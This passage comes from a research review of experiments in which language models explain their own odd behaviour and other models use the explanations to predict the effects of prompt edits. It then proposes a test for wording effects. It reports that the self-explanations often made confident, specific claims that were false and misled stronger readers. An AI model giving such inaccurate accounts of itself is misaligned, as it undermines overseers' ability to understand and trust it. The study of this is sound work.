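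Karvonen and colleagues applied this test to models they had trained to explain their own odd behaviour. Other models read the explanations and predicted the effects of edits. Weaker models predicted better with the explanations, but stronger models did worse because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false. A stronger model can already predict the effects of edits fairly well, so a wrong explanation can reduce its accuracy more than a right one improves it.

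Results from planted hints can also overstate how useful explanations are. Karvonen and colleagues describe a training method by Hase and Potts (2026) that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. Researchers who plant a hint know in advance which part of the prompt to ask about, whereas in an ordinary prompt any word could matter.

The readers in these experiments were language models. People may use explanations differently and might be easier or harder to mislead, so the results don't show whether explanations would help a person forecast a model's answers.

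### A test for wording alone

None of these experiments isolates the forecast that would matter most for framing effects, namely which answers will change, and in which direction, between two wordings that people have agreed are equivalent. A researcher testing this would run each wording many times to separate real effects from ordinary variation, and would include a model that the forecaster had never encountered.

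Huang's moral dilemmas suggest that wording matters most when a model is nearly undecided, so a forecaster could do fairly well just by identifying those cases. This makes a baseline that always predicts "no change" too easy to beat. The researcher should therefore include a baseline that uses only how divided the model's answers were under the original wording. To beat that baseline, a forecaster would also have to know something about the new wording.
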